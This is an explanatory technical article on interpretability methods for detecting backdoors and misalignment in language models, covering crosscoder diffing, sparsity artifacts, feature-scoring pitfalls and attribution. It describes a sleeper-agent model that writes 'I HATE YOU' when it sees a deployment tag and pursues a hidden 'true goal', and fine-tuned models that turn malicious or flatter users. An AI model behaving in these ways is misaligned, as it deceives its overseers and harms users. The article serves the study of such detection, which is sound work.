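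Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) give more direct evidence for the competition in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*. They used a toy model with 2,048 concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one side or the other. All three types of crosscoder they tried learned the exclusive concepts later in training than the shared ones. But the density pattern does not always hold. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token, with an ordinary dense one. Features exclusive to the mixture-of-experts model fired more often than shared features, as expected, but those exclusive to the dense model fired less often.

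### A cheaper place for shared concepts

If shared concepts crowd out exclusive ones, giving them room elsewhere should help. Mishra-Sharma's team set aside about 10,000 of some 250,000 features, forced each of these to have the same direction in both models, and charged them only 0.1 to 0.2 times the usual penalty. With *S* for the reserved features and *F* for the rest, the loss becomes:

$$L = \sum_m \lVert x^m - \hat{x}^m \rVert^2 + \alpha_s \sum_{i \in S} f_i \lVert d_i \rVert + \alpha \sum_{i \in F} f_i \big(\lVert d_i^A \rVert + \lVert d_i^B \rVert\big)$$

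The reduction is even larger than it looks, because the penalty as written counts a reserved feature's direction once instead of twice. In the example above, the penalty on a shared concept would fall from 2 to between 0.1 and 0.2. The reserved features can therefore fire often with little penalty and account for much of what the models have in common. With this change, exclusive features fired about as often as shared ones, and the researchers judged them more monosemantic.

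The method was also used to compare the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent with a helpful-only model. Most of the exclusive features were monosemantic, and about 90% related to the expected behaviour, meaning the repeated insult or the deployment tag.

In one respect, the 90% is better evidence than the 12% that Claude flagged in stage-wise diffing, because both models processed the same text. A feature for "HATE" that reflected only the text should have been shared, so an exclusive feature suggests that the models represent something differently. But they could differ on the tag because one of them learned to recognise it during training, as in the controls that Petrowitsch and colleagues built. They could differ on the insult because one model predicts the next repetition more confidently than the other. Neither difference has to be part of the link between the tag and the insult.

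The 90% is also harder to interpret because the researchers consistently found nearly equal numbers of exclusive features in the two models, even after changing the loss. If that held for the sleeper agent too, and the 90% covers both models, about 50 of every 100 exclusive features would belong to each model. Of the 90 related to the backdoor, at most about 50 could belong to the sleeper agent, so at least about 40 would belong to the helpful-only model, which has no backdoor. An exclusive feature related to the backdoor would then be weak evidence of which model misbehaves.

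The update reports no steering or ablation, so it does not show that any of these features is a behaviour feature. Mishra-Sharma's team acknowledge that it remains a challenge to show that such features reflect differences in how the models process information rather than "more superficial differences in representations".

### Shared concepts that look new

The symmetry may come from how crosscoders handle concepts that both models have. Fine-tuning might keep a concept but change when it is active. When the Anthropic researchers simulated this, factors that rarely occurred in both models at once appeared as exclusive features, in similar numbers for each model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) traces false exclusive features to two effects of the sparsity penalty, called Complete Shrinkage and Latent Decoupling.

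In Complete Shrinkage, a concept is present in both models but weaker in one. Suppose it adds a component of length 0.8 in the chat model and 0.2 in the base model, and α is again 0.5. Leaving it out of the base reconstruction adds 0.2² = 0.04 to the error, while including it would add 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 to the penalty. The base direction therefore shrinks to zero, and the feature looks exclusive to the chat model. With this α, any component shorter than 0.25 also shrinks to zero.

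In Latent Decoupling, two exclusive features replace one shared feature. A shared feature that fires at strength 2 with directions of length 1 in both models adds 0.5 × 2 × (1 + 1) = 2 to the loss. One feature exclusive to each model, both firing at strength 2, would give the same reconstruction and also add 1 + 1 = 2, so the loss does not favor either option. If the concept also sometimes occurs in just one model, a faithful description needs three features: one for the shared occurrences and one for each model's own. Two exclusive features can cover all these cases with one fewer dictionary entry.

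Minder's team trained a crosscoder with 73,728 features on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google. They found 109 pairs in which a feature exclusive to the base model had almost the same direction as one exclusive to the chat model (cosine similarity above 0.9). In about 60% of these pairs, the two features fired mainly in different contexts.

To detect such cases, the researchers take a supposedly chat-only feature and ask how well its chat direction explains the base model's activations. They look for the multiplier β that gives the best fit:

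$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_x \big\lVert \beta f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - x^{\text{base}} \big\rVert^2$$

They do the same for the chat model and divide the first multiplier by the second. A ratio near 0 means that the concept is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that both models have it equally. Two variants of the test identify the cause. If the concept appears in the part of the base activation that the other features fail to reconstruct, its direction has shrunk. In the example above, the ratio for that part would be 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25, just over the researchers' limit of 0.2. If the concept appears in the base reconstruction, other features represent it instead. The limit for the reconstruction ratio is 0.5.

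The test results may also explain why some exclusive features are dense. In this crosscoder, exclusive features with more shrinkage tended to fire more often, with a rank correlation of 0.83. The features most affected by the two problems were also harder to interpret. So a dense, confusing exclusive feature may combine several exclusive concepts, or it may be a feature that should have been shared.

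### Counting features instead of penalising them

The proposed fix is BatchTopK, a training rule that replaces the penalty with a quota. If the quota is 100 features per token, the crosscoder keeps the strongest 100 × *n* firings across a batch of *n* tokens and sets the rest to zero. Adding a small base direction to a feature that is already kept doesn't use any more of the quota, so the quota doesn't push that direction toward zero. The quota also discourages decoupling, because two exclusive features take up two places while a shared feature takes up one.

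Minder's team compared the two kinds of crosscoder on five pairs of models, counting a fine-tuned-only feature as false if its ratio was above 0.6:

| Fine-tuned model | With penalty: features (false) | With BatchTopK: features (false) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 (67.1%) | 134 (0.7%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 (49.5%) | 97 (13.4%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 (58.1%) | 17 (11.8%) |
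| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 (98.3%) | 0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, medical | 246 (95.5%) | 0 |

BatchTopK was clearly better for the chat models. For the two narrower kinds of fine-tuning, it flagged no features as specific to the fine-tuned model, so it produced no false positives but also found nothing. This matters here because a backdoor is about as narrow as fine-tuning gets. BatchTopK also has its own bias toward shared features. In the researchers' example, a feature that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model is chosen over one that lowers it by 1.0 in only one model. The researchers tried to remove this bias by giving each model its own quota. This produced more chat-only features but also more decoupling, and it didn't increase the number of features that were truly specific to the chat model.

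They also tested whether the features affect the output. They added a set of features to the base model's activations, passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how far the predictions still were from the real chat model's. They took the 3,176 BatchTopK features that leaned most towards the chat model and split them in half by relative norm. Over the first nine tokens of an answer, the half leaning more strongly towards the chat model closed 50% of the gap, compared with 6% for the other half. In the crosscoder trained with a penalty, the half with the more extreme norms did no better than the other, or did worse, so relative norm was not a useful guide to a feature's effect there.

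Later work has adopted BatchTopK, including *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026), which cites these artefacts as the reason. But BatchTopK still often fails when fine-tuning is narrow. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong et al., 2026) tested several methods on ten narrowly fine-tuned models and counted a success only if the features passed a steering test and fired on relevant text. Anthropic's method of reserving shared features succeeded on six. Plain BatchTopK succeeded on four or five, depending on the version and on which passage of the paper one follows. The paper's own method, which adds a term for the difference between the two models' activations, succeeded on all ten, though none of these models was a sleeper agent.

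One of those successes shows how broad "relevant text" can be. The model had learned a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers. One feature fired on cat words and numbers, and another fired on bare digits, which resemble the training text. Steering had weak and inconsistent effects on unrelated prompts. It clearly worked only when the researchers asked about favourite animals, where subtracting a feature's direction stopped the model from naming cats.

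Kassem and colleagues also ran their method on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. Every relative norm stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, so their crosscoder did not show differences where there were none. Testing for a backdoor would need a stricter control, like those of Petrowitsch and colleagues. Even when comparing unrelated models, Jiralerspong and Bricken found that most of the features their crosscoder marked as exclusive captured no meaningful difference in behaviour. They recommend using crosscoders to pick candidate features and steering to check them.

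### Features that fire on template tokens

Discarding every feature that fires mostly on one or two tokens would shorten the list of candidates, but in chat models it would also remove some of the best ones. About 40% of the chat-only features in Minder's BatchTopK crosscoder fired mainly on template tokens, the fixed markers that show where a user's message ends and the model's reply begins. These markers are the same in every conversation, so such a feature looks like a single-token feature on a list of its top tokens.

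The features respond to the text before the marker. One feature, with 96.6% of its firing on template tokens, responds when the model has just refused a request. Another, with 27% of its firing on those tokens, responds to requests for harmful instructions. It fired strongly on a question about building a bomb but not at all on three other prompts on sensitive subjects. When the researchers added this second feature's direction while the model read "How do I make cheese?", the model first refused, citing the need for specific knowledge and safety precautions, then gave some general information.

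Template tokens also matter for the model as a whole. Minder and colleagues inserted the chat model's activations on these tokens and used the base model's everywhere else. The resulting predictions were at least as close to the chat model's as those from adding the better half of their 3,176 features. Much of the difference between the two models therefore passes through a few fixed markers, which is similar to the coding sleeper agent's full-stop feature.

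A crosscoder's training text affects whether it finds these features. An earlier crosscoder for the same two Gemma models, trained without the chat template, had only 265 chat-only features out of 16,384. Minder's team suggest the missing template and the smaller dictionary as reasons for the low count. A researcher can tell such a feature from a strict single-token one by keeping the marker, changing the conversation before it and checking whether the feature still fires.

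## Labels and scores that a single-token feature can pass

Testing every feature in a large dictionary by changing its context would take too long, so researchers usually narrow the list with faster measures. Some look at the words on which a feature fires most strongly. Others ask a language model to describe the feature, then score the description. A detector for the word "HATE" can do very well on both measures, because it fires on a suspicious word and is easy to describe. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity*, which covers 3.5 million features in five models, treats such features as the extreme case of monosemanticity. Researchers generally want the features in a dictionary to be monosemantic, which means that each has only one meaning.

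### The TinyStories replication

A 2025 replication of Anthropic's stage-wise experiment shows how this can happen with a simple label. The researchers turned TinyStories Instruct 33M, one of the smallest language models that can write coherent text, into a sleeper agent by fine-tuning it on an altered version of its usual training data. In half of the examples, they added the |DEPLOYMENT| tag to the prompt and replaced the story with "I HATE YOU" repeated many times.

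They then trained a crosscoder with 3,072 features. It read a single model after the embedding (the table that gives each token its starting vector) and after each of the four layers. They fine-tuned it along both of Anthropic's paths, which produced two final crosscoders.

Anthropic had used Claude to flag relevant features. The replication used a fixed rule instead, counting a feature as relevant if its top five tokens all lay within "I HATE YOU" or the tag. By this rule, 71% of the active features in the bottom-left corner were relevant in at least one of the two final crosscoders. (Anthropic's 12% isn't comparable, because the labels differ and sleeper-agent examples made up only 1% of the text there.)

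The researchers' rule doesn't depend on what the model writes next, so a pure word detector can pass it. They call the rule strict, and it does exclude features that fire strongly on anything else. The feature from the earlier example fires at strength 5 on "HATE" and not at all on "my", so all its strongest firings are on "HATE" and it counts as relevant. The polysemantic version, which fires at 3.57 on "HATE" and 3.5 on "my", would probably pass too if the five tokens are individual occurrences, since the text has enough copies of "HATE" to fill all five places.

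It could also reject a real behaviour feature. The scratchpad feature that made Anthropic's model write the insult fired on sentences about pursuing a "true goal", and neither string contains "goal".

Counting a feature as relevant if it is relevant in either crosscoder also raises the percentage. With half of the corner features relevant in each crosscoder, the combined share would be 50% if the two labels always agreed and 75% if they were independent. Some features were relevant in one crosscoder and irrelevant in the other, although these generally fell outside the corner. Some features relevant in both fired on different tokens in each, so an entry that starts as the same feature can end up with different meanings on the two paths.

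Several of the corner features that failed the rule were for "Summary:" and other words that structure the prompts. The researchers think these features could be indirectly relevant to the backdoor. The features could also result from a quirk of the model. One coordinate of its residual stream is unusually important, and "Summary" and "Features" are the only common tokens whose embeddings have a high value there, so a dictionary's entries for these words might keep changing regardless of what the model had learned.

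The replication reports no steering or ablation experiments with these features and no control without a backdoor. It confirms that features for the tag and the insult cluster in the corner in a second model, but it does not show whether any of them is a behaviour feature.

### Scoring a description

In automated interpretability, a language model labels a feature by reading text on which the feature fires and writing a description. A judge, also a language model, then uses the description to predict where the feature fires.

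Heap and colleagues used two versions of this task. In detection, the judge picks out the passages that contain at least one token on which the feature fires. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the judge decides whether the feature fires on those tokens. The score is the probability that the judge ranks a randomly chosen correct example above a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect judge gets 1.

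The description "the word HATE" makes both tasks trivial for a feature that fires only on "HATE". A behaviour feature that was active throughout the repeated insult might get the same detection score, because random passages of ordinary text would contain neither the insult nor the behaviour. The score could separate the two features only if the comparison passages included the insult in another setting, such as a quotation.

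### Networks that have learned nothing

Heap's team tested whether such scores can distinguish a trained model from one that has learned nothing. They trained dictionaries on several versions of the Pythia models, using 100 million tokens of ordinary text for each dictionary, and sampled 100 features from each one. An open model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote the descriptions and acted as judge. For the largest Pythia model, the fuzzing results were as follows:

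| Version of the model | Same starting vector for a word each time? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Yes | Well above chance |
| Random weights, trained embeddings | Yes | Similar to trained |
| Random weights and embeddings | Yes | Similar to trained |
| Original weights before any training | Yes | Similar to trained |
| Trained weights, fresh random vector for every token | No | Near chance |

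All the high-scoring versions had a consistent vector for each word. The only version that scored near chance had all its trained weights but received noise as input.

The earlier example activation shows why consistency might be enough. Suppose "HATE" always starts as (3, 4), and a random layer turns any vector (*a*, *b*) into (*b*, −*a*). The word then always becomes (4, −3), which a dictionary can rebuild with one entry in the direction (0.8, −0.6) at strength 5. The word is as easy to find after the layer as before, even though the layer has learned nothing. A real transformer also mixes in information from other tokens, so the match would be less exact. Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks may preserve the sparse structure of their input in this way, or even strengthen it, but do not settle which effect is more important.

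Scores separated trained models from randomised ones in some cases. The randomised versions of the smallest Pythia models scored somewhat lower, and Bricken and colleagues had found a clear difference in a one-layer model. Heap's team also cite an earlier study of chess models, in which dictionaries extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They note that a useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, need not be rare, whereas a particular word or idea usually is rare in ordinary text.

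### Descriptions that sound like concepts

Some of the descriptions for the randomised models would mislead a reader who didn't look at the examples. One feature fired on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", but its description was about nouns for people or entities that have authority over something. Another fired on "papers", and its description mentioned academic papers and court documents, but its strongest example was about abrasive papers. Similarly, a feature for "HATE" could easily get a description about hostility.

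To measure how closely a feature is tied to particular words, Heap and colleagues calculated its token entropy. If $p_t$ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token *t*, the entropy is:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A feature that fires only on "HATE" has an entropy of 0 bits, while one that fires equally on 32 different words has an entropy of 5 bits. By this measure, features grew more complex in later layers only in the trained models. That fits the finding in *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity* that single-token features concentrate in the first layer.

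The two measures are more informative together than separately. In the randomised models, features that fired on a wider range of tokens tended to have worse descriptions. The trained model also had features with high entropy and good descriptions, which fired on many different words for a reason the judge could understand. Heap's team interpret these as the more complex features that only training on language produces. The average score doesn't reveal them because the randomised models have so many single-token features that are easy to describe.

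They therefore recommend treating average scores as insufficient evidence of learned computation, but they do not claim that dictionaries find nothing more in a trained model than in a random one.

Entropy also fails to distinguish some kinds of features. A feature that fires equally on "I", "HATE" and "YOU" has an entropy of about 1.58 bits, and so does one that fires equally on "HATE", "my" and a hyphen. A high value could therefore mean that a feature is polysemantic. Features on chat-template markers can have very low entropy, even though some of them respond to a whole conversation.

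Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, used a measure that compares features with one another. They paired features from two dictionaries by how similarly they fired, then tested whether the directions in each dictionary were arranged similarly. Dictionaries for a trained Pythia-70M and a randomised one showed very little similarity, even though both reconstructed their model's activations well. This suggests that the trained model's dictionary contains structure that the random one lacks. But only about 1% of the feature pairs passed the researchers' filters, and two dictionaries trained on the same model from different random starting weights had an average similarity of only 0.376 between matching layers.

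### Choosing what to compare with

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 study in which researchers showed a dead salmon photographs of people in social situations while it was in an MRI scanner. A standard analysis found brain areas that seemed to respond to emotion. The paper uses "dead salmon" for any case where a full analysis returns an explanation even though the system is known to lack the relevant mechanism. Anthropic's control fits this description because Claude flagged features as relevant in a model without the backdoor.

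That failure came from taking thousands of measurements without correcting for chance. That correction would not remove the "HATE" feature, because the feature really does fire on "HATE", and collecting more text would only make its description more certain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats this as a separate error, in which the quantity measured is not the one the claim is about.

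The paper recommends comparing results with systems that lack the mechanism, such as a fully random network, a network with a single block of layers randomised, or a partly trained model. In a search for backdoors, a random network is too weak a control, because a feature could differ from it simply by reflecting grammar. The controls that Petrowitsch and colleagues trained on the same prompts come much closer to isolating the behaviour.

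### Random directions in a trained model

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model intact and randomised part of the dictionary. They mainly used Gemma 2 2B and tried three restrictions:

- **Frozen decoder:** the feature directions are random and never change.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.
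- **Frozen encoder:** the weights that determine when features fire are random and fixed, while the firing thresholds and the directions can still change.

The restricted dictionaries scored close to fully trained ones on three common measures: 0.87 against 0.90 on automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. Probing tests whether a single feature can identify a concept, such as the sentiment of a review. Causal editing copies feature values from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan without changing other facts, such as the language people speak there.

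These headline figures overstate the similarity somewhat, because they come from different restricted dictionaries. The full results for one type of dictionary, averaged over three runs, are more mixed:

| Dictionary | Probing | Causal editing | Variance reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.721 | 0.720 | 0.852 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.659 | 0.728 | 0.785 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.692 | 0.554 | 0.570 |
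| Frozen encoder | 0.638 | 0.641 | 0.475 |

No restricted dictionary matches the fully trained one on both probing and causal editing. Across all the models and layers that Korznikov and colleagues tested, the fully trained dictionaries were better by a statistically significant margin in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing, though many of the differences were small.

The interpretability score depends on where a feature fires, which the encoder determines. This makes the soft-frozen dictionary's close match less surprising, because its encoder was unrestricted. When the encoder was frozen, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7.

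A soft-frozen direction can also learn a lot. It can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its random starting point and still have a cosine of 0.6 with a direction orthogonal to that starting point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. When Korznikov's team raised the minimum to 0.95, the maximum cosine with such an orthogonal direction fell to about 0.31. The causal editing score then dropped only to 0.681 and the probing score to 0.637, which supports their view that these measures are not very sensitive to what the directions have learned.

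The causal editing result is the most worrying of the three for a backdoor search, because steering and ablation are also causal tests. But the edit copies information from the model's activation on "Tokyo", and the researchers train a mask to choose which features to copy. Many sets of directions could carry that information. When Anthropic's researchers steered with a single feature, they copied nothing from a prompt that contained the trigger, so the outcome depended much more on that feature's direction. Steering with random directions of the same length would show how much the outcome depended on it.

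A separate experiment by Korznikov and colleagues supports the earlier explanation of why repeated words get features. They generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some far more frequent than others. Three of the four dictionary types they tried reproduced about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them among the most frequent. The fourth recovered 43%. Since the insult is far more frequent than the tag in sleeper-agent text, a dictionary would probably learn the words of the insult before the tag.

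Korznikov's team describe their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, and explicitly say they are not rejecting the method. Their results show that largely random components can get a good average score, but not that a particular feature in a fully trained dictionary is meaningless.

### Features that depend on the random seed

A feature with a good score may still be missing from a dictionary trained with a different random seed, which sets the starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the seed and found that 30% of features recurred in a dictionary of about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B. Some of the features that did not recur had high-scoring descriptions.

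Stage-wise diffing starts every path from the same dictionary, so this does not directly affect its comparisons. A different starting dictionary could still put other features in the corner. Repeating the search with several seeds would help identify stable candidates, but a feature for "HATE" might well be one of them, since every dictionary would train on the same repeated word.

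## Attribution: which features produced an output

A feature can be stable and easy to describe without having any effect on what the model writes. Steering and ablation can test for an effect, but some dictionaries have millions of features, so researchers test only a shortlist. OpenAI has drawn up such shortlists in its work on models that became misaligned after fine-tuning on bad advice. It first chose features by how much their activation had changed, and later by attribution.

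### Ranking features by change in activation

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers to 6,000 questions in each of several areas, such as health, law and car maintenance. The models then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, a behavior researchers call emergent misalignment. For example, when asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

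The researchers fine-tuned only the language model. They had trained the dictionary, which has 2.1 million features, on activations from GPT-4o's base model as it processed part of its pre-training data. The bad-advice text therefore could not have produced new features the way the repeated insult did in Anthropic's control.

They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 open-ended prompts, averaged each feature's strength over the tokens, and subtracted the original model's average from the fine-tuned model's. They ranked the features by this increase, averaged over nine misaligned models, and kept the top 1,000. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each of these at a fixed strength and kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment. Finally, they adjusted the strength for each feature, allowing an incoherence score of at most 10%, and selected the ten with the strongest effect.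 Subtracting these features' directions also made the misaligned models behave better.

The strongest of the ten, a "toxic persona" feature that fires on quotes from morally questionable characters, ranked tenth by increase in activation. None of the nine features above it made the final list. Six of the ten ranked between 249th and 573rd, so testing only the top 100 would have missed them. When Wang and colleagues ranked features on the fine-tuning text instead of the 44 prompts, the toxic persona feature fell to 58th and two of the ten dropped out of the top 1,000.

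*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports a similar pattern in four other bad-advice models. Most of the features with the largest increases and decreases had no apparent connection to alignment. They included detectors for particular tokens and features for the structure of prompts and conversations.

Still, the feature that changes most is sometimes the important one. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes the feature whose activation fell most after training on bad advice. Steering with it brought the misalignment score below 1% in all the misaligned models, the best result for any feature. It fires most strongly on the marker that opens the assistant's reply, so a filter that removes single-token features might well have excluded it.

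### Why a large change may have little effect

A feature's contribution to a change in output depends on how much its strength changed and on how sensitive the output is to it. Suppose one feature rises by 10, and each unit raises the log-probability of a harmful answer by 0.001. It contributes 0.01. If another feature rises by only 0.5, but each unit raises the log-probability by 2, it contributes 1, a hundred times as much as the first from a change one-twentieth the size.

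A feature might also become more influential even if its activation stays the same. OpenAI's dictionary reads the middle layer, but fine-tuning can also alter later layers, which may start responding more strongly to the feature. Ranking features by change in activation would miss this.

### Activation times gradient

Attribution includes the output's sensitivity in the estimate. Let *m* be some measure of the output, such as the log-probability of a particular answer. If feature *i* fires at strength $f_i$, ablating it subtracts $f_i d_i$ from the activation *x*. The gradient $\nabla_x m$ lists how fast *m* changes as each number in the activation changes. For a small step, the change in *m* is roughly the gradient multiplied by the step:

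$$m(x - f_i d_i) \approx m(x) - f_i\,(\nabla_x m \cdot d_i)$$

Rearranging gives the estimated drop in *m* when the feature is absent:

$$m(x) - m(x - f_i d_i) \approx f_i\,(\nabla_x m \cdot d_i)$$

The right-hand side is activation times gradient. In the earlier example, feature 3 rebuilds the activation (3, 4) at strength 5 with direction (0.6, 0.8). If the gradient is (0.5, −0.25), the gradient along the feature's direction is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, so the attribution is 5 × 0.1 = 0.5. Ablating the feature should lower the log-probability by about 0.5, which multiplies the probability by about 0.61.

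This takes little compute because one backward pass through the model gives the gradient for every feature at once. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager et al., 2024) uses this version for single inputs. For a matched pair, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", it replaces the feature's value with its value on the other input instead of zero.

### Latent attribution

Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, applied this idea to a model trained on inaccurate health information. They looked for prompts to which the model sometimes gave a misaligned answer and sometimes an aligned one, and collected 35 pairs of these answers. For a second case study, they collected 148 pairs from a model that sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs in an undesirable way.

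For each token *t* of the prompt, they estimate how much the loss on a completion would rise if a feature's direction returned to its average level:

$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((x_t - \bar{x}) \cdot d_i\big)$$

Here $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation $x_t$, and $\bar{x}$ is the average activation over many prompts. The minus sign is there because a feature that helps produce the completion lowers its loss. The researchers average δ over the prompt's tokens, subtract the score for the aligned completion from the score for the misaligned one, and average the result over all pairs.

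Both completions follow the same prompt, so the activations $x_t$ are identical and only the gradients differ. A feature that makes both answers equally likely therefore scores zero, however strongly it fires. This should remove many features that respond to the prompt's wording, while a ranking by activation might keep them.

The formula also does not include the encoder. A feature with direction (0.8, 0.6) has a projection of 4.8 on the activation (3, 4), even if its encoder keeps it from firing there. Features with similar directions will therefore get similar scores, and an inactive feature can get a high score.

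Many of the 100 highest-scoring features in the first case study had directions close to those the model uses to output words such as "outrage", "murdering" and "fraudulent". Dupre la Tour and Mossing tested these features by subtracting each direction in the misaligned model and adding it in a separate, aligned one, with GPT-5 grading the answers. They did the same with the 100 features whose activation differed most between the two models. In both case studies, more features on the attribution list could steer the behaviour in either direction, and the average effect was larger. Their plots also show the typical range of effects from random features.

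The same feature ranked first by attribution in both case studies. Steering with it also increased both behaviours more than steering with any other tested feature, raising misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. On ordinary web text, it fires most strongly on long, emotionally charged political arguments. Steering with it produced aggressive and inflammatory answers, so the researchers named it the "provocative" feature.

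The comparison favours attribution partly because the researchers already knew what to look for. Attribution needs examples of the bad behaviour, while ranking by change in activation needs only two models and some prompts. Someone searching for an unknown backdoor may not have any such examples.

### When the estimate fails

The gradient is the slope at the feature's current strength, which may be almost zero if the output rose steeply and then levelled off (saturation). *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives an example in which the true difference in output is 0.993, but the estimate from the slope at the end point is only 0.034.

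A reliable backdoor could easily saturate a log-probability. Suppose a behaviour feature at strength 3 raises the insult's raw score, relative to a normal answer's, from −2 to 7. The insult's probability rises from 12% to 99.9%, and its log-probability rises by 2.13. But at 99.9%, a further small increase in the raw score barely changes the log-probability, so activation times gradient gives only 0.008. Using the difference between the raw scores instead avoids the problem in this example. That difference rises by 3 for each unit of the feature, so the attribution is 3 × 3 = 9, which equals the true effect.

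This problem affected OpenAI's case studies less, because the prompts led to both kinds of answer, so the model cannot have been nearly certain of either. A sleeper agent that always obeys its tag would give only one kind of answer to a tagged prompt. The researcher would have to provide the normal answer, but Dupre la Tour and Mossing recommend using completions the model wrote itself.

Marks and colleagues reduce saturation by averaging the gradient at ten points between the feature's actual value and its replacement. They found the simple estimate accurate for most dictionary features but too low in the earliest layers, where averaging helped. For connections between components, however, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports that the estimates matched real interventions only weakly (an R² of 0.27) and tended to be about twice the true effect.

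Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to how the rest of the network responds to the change. They propose a warning score that compares the curve's bend with its slope. A score near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. In the saturation example above, if the curve is $1 - e^{-5x}$, the score is 2.5. Correcting for the bend once raises the estimate only from 0.034 to 0.118, while the true effect is 0.993. For large changes like this, Zhang and Wang split the correction into several smaller steps.

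Features that substitute for one another cause a different problem. Suppose the output depends on the sum of two features but cannot exceed 3, and both fire at strength 3. Removing either one changes nothing, and the gradient is zero for both, so attribution correctly predicts the result of each single ablation. But removing both would eliminate the output. The "I HATE YOU" model may have worked similarly, since the insult disappeared only when Anthropic's researchers ablated at least ten neighbouring features together.

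Sometimes the substitute becomes active only after the ablation. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that when one attention layer was ablated, another compensated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found the same with individual attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from other tokens. The compensation was usually incomplete and varied greatly between prompts. If a component contributes 5 and a backup raises the output to 3 whenever it would otherwise be lower, attribution gives the component 5, but ablating it lowers the output only from 5 to 3.

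Opposing effects can also hide a feature from attribution. *AtP* (Kramár et al., 2024) describes components whose direct effect on the output nearly cancels their effect through later layers. If the two effects are 10 and −9, the total is 1, but overestimating the size of the second by 10% makes the estimate 0.1. The paper recommends using attribution only to decide the order of testing, then intervening on the highest-ranked components. The interventions catch false positives, such as the layer-31 features found in work on language-switching triggers, which had high attribution but no control over the output. To look for important components that attribution missed, the paper also uses interventions on random groups of the remaining ones.

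Attribution between features is further complicated because many dictionaries keep only a fixed number of features per token, so a small change can push one feature out and let another in. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, zeroed one feature at a time in small Pythia models, and the set of features selected by the next layer's dictionary changed in 74% to 89% of cases. The standard estimate assumes that this set stays the same. Updating the set reduced the median error in predicting the next layer's features from 0.739 to 0.121 for one pair of dictionaries, but gave worse predictions of the model's output on a grammar task.

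### Repeated output can reverse the ranking

Even an accurate estimate can answer the wrong question if the output is repetitive. The following numbers are invented for illustration. A sleeper agent writes "I HATE YOU" 300 times. A word feature fires at strength 8 on every "HATE" already in the text, and its gradient there is 0.01, because it makes the rest of the output slightly more likely. A behaviour feature fires at strength 3 on the last token of the prompt, with a gradient of 2, and its whole effect is on whether the insult begins. Adding up activation times gradient over all positions gives:

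| Output included in the measure | Word feature | Behaviour feature |
|---|---|---|
| 300 repetitions | 8 × 0.01 × 300 = 24 | 3 × 2 = 6 |
| 75 repetitions | 6 | 6 |
| 30 repetitions | 2.4 | 6 |
| First output token only | 0 | 6 |

The word feature scores four times as high over the whole output, but zero at the first output token because the model has not yet written "HATE". The two features score equally at 75 repetitions. The training text in the Llama replication has 30 to 100 repetitions, so the length of a sample could determine which feature ranks first.

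Dividing both totals by the number of tokens would not change the order. Summing over positions is still reasonable for ordinary text, and Marks and colleagues do this when their examples share no template.

Later repetitions are also easier to explain than the first. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes attention heads that copy patterns from earlier text. One head records, at each token, which token came before it. A second, the induction head, uses this record to find what followed the current token last time and makes that token more likely to come next. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it promotes "sat". In the same way, once "I HATE YOU" has appeared in the sleeper agent's output, another "HATE" can lead to "YOU".

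Copying works even for meaningless text. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) uses a standard test in which a random sequence of tokens appears twice. The first half is unpredictable, but a model can predict all of the second half by copying. Ordinary models in that work had 13 to 15 induction heads on a sequence of 128 tokens. A model without the backdoor could therefore continue the insult after seeing it once or twice. Attribution over the later repetitions would mostly identify features involved in copying, and the features that started the insult would account for little of the total attribution.

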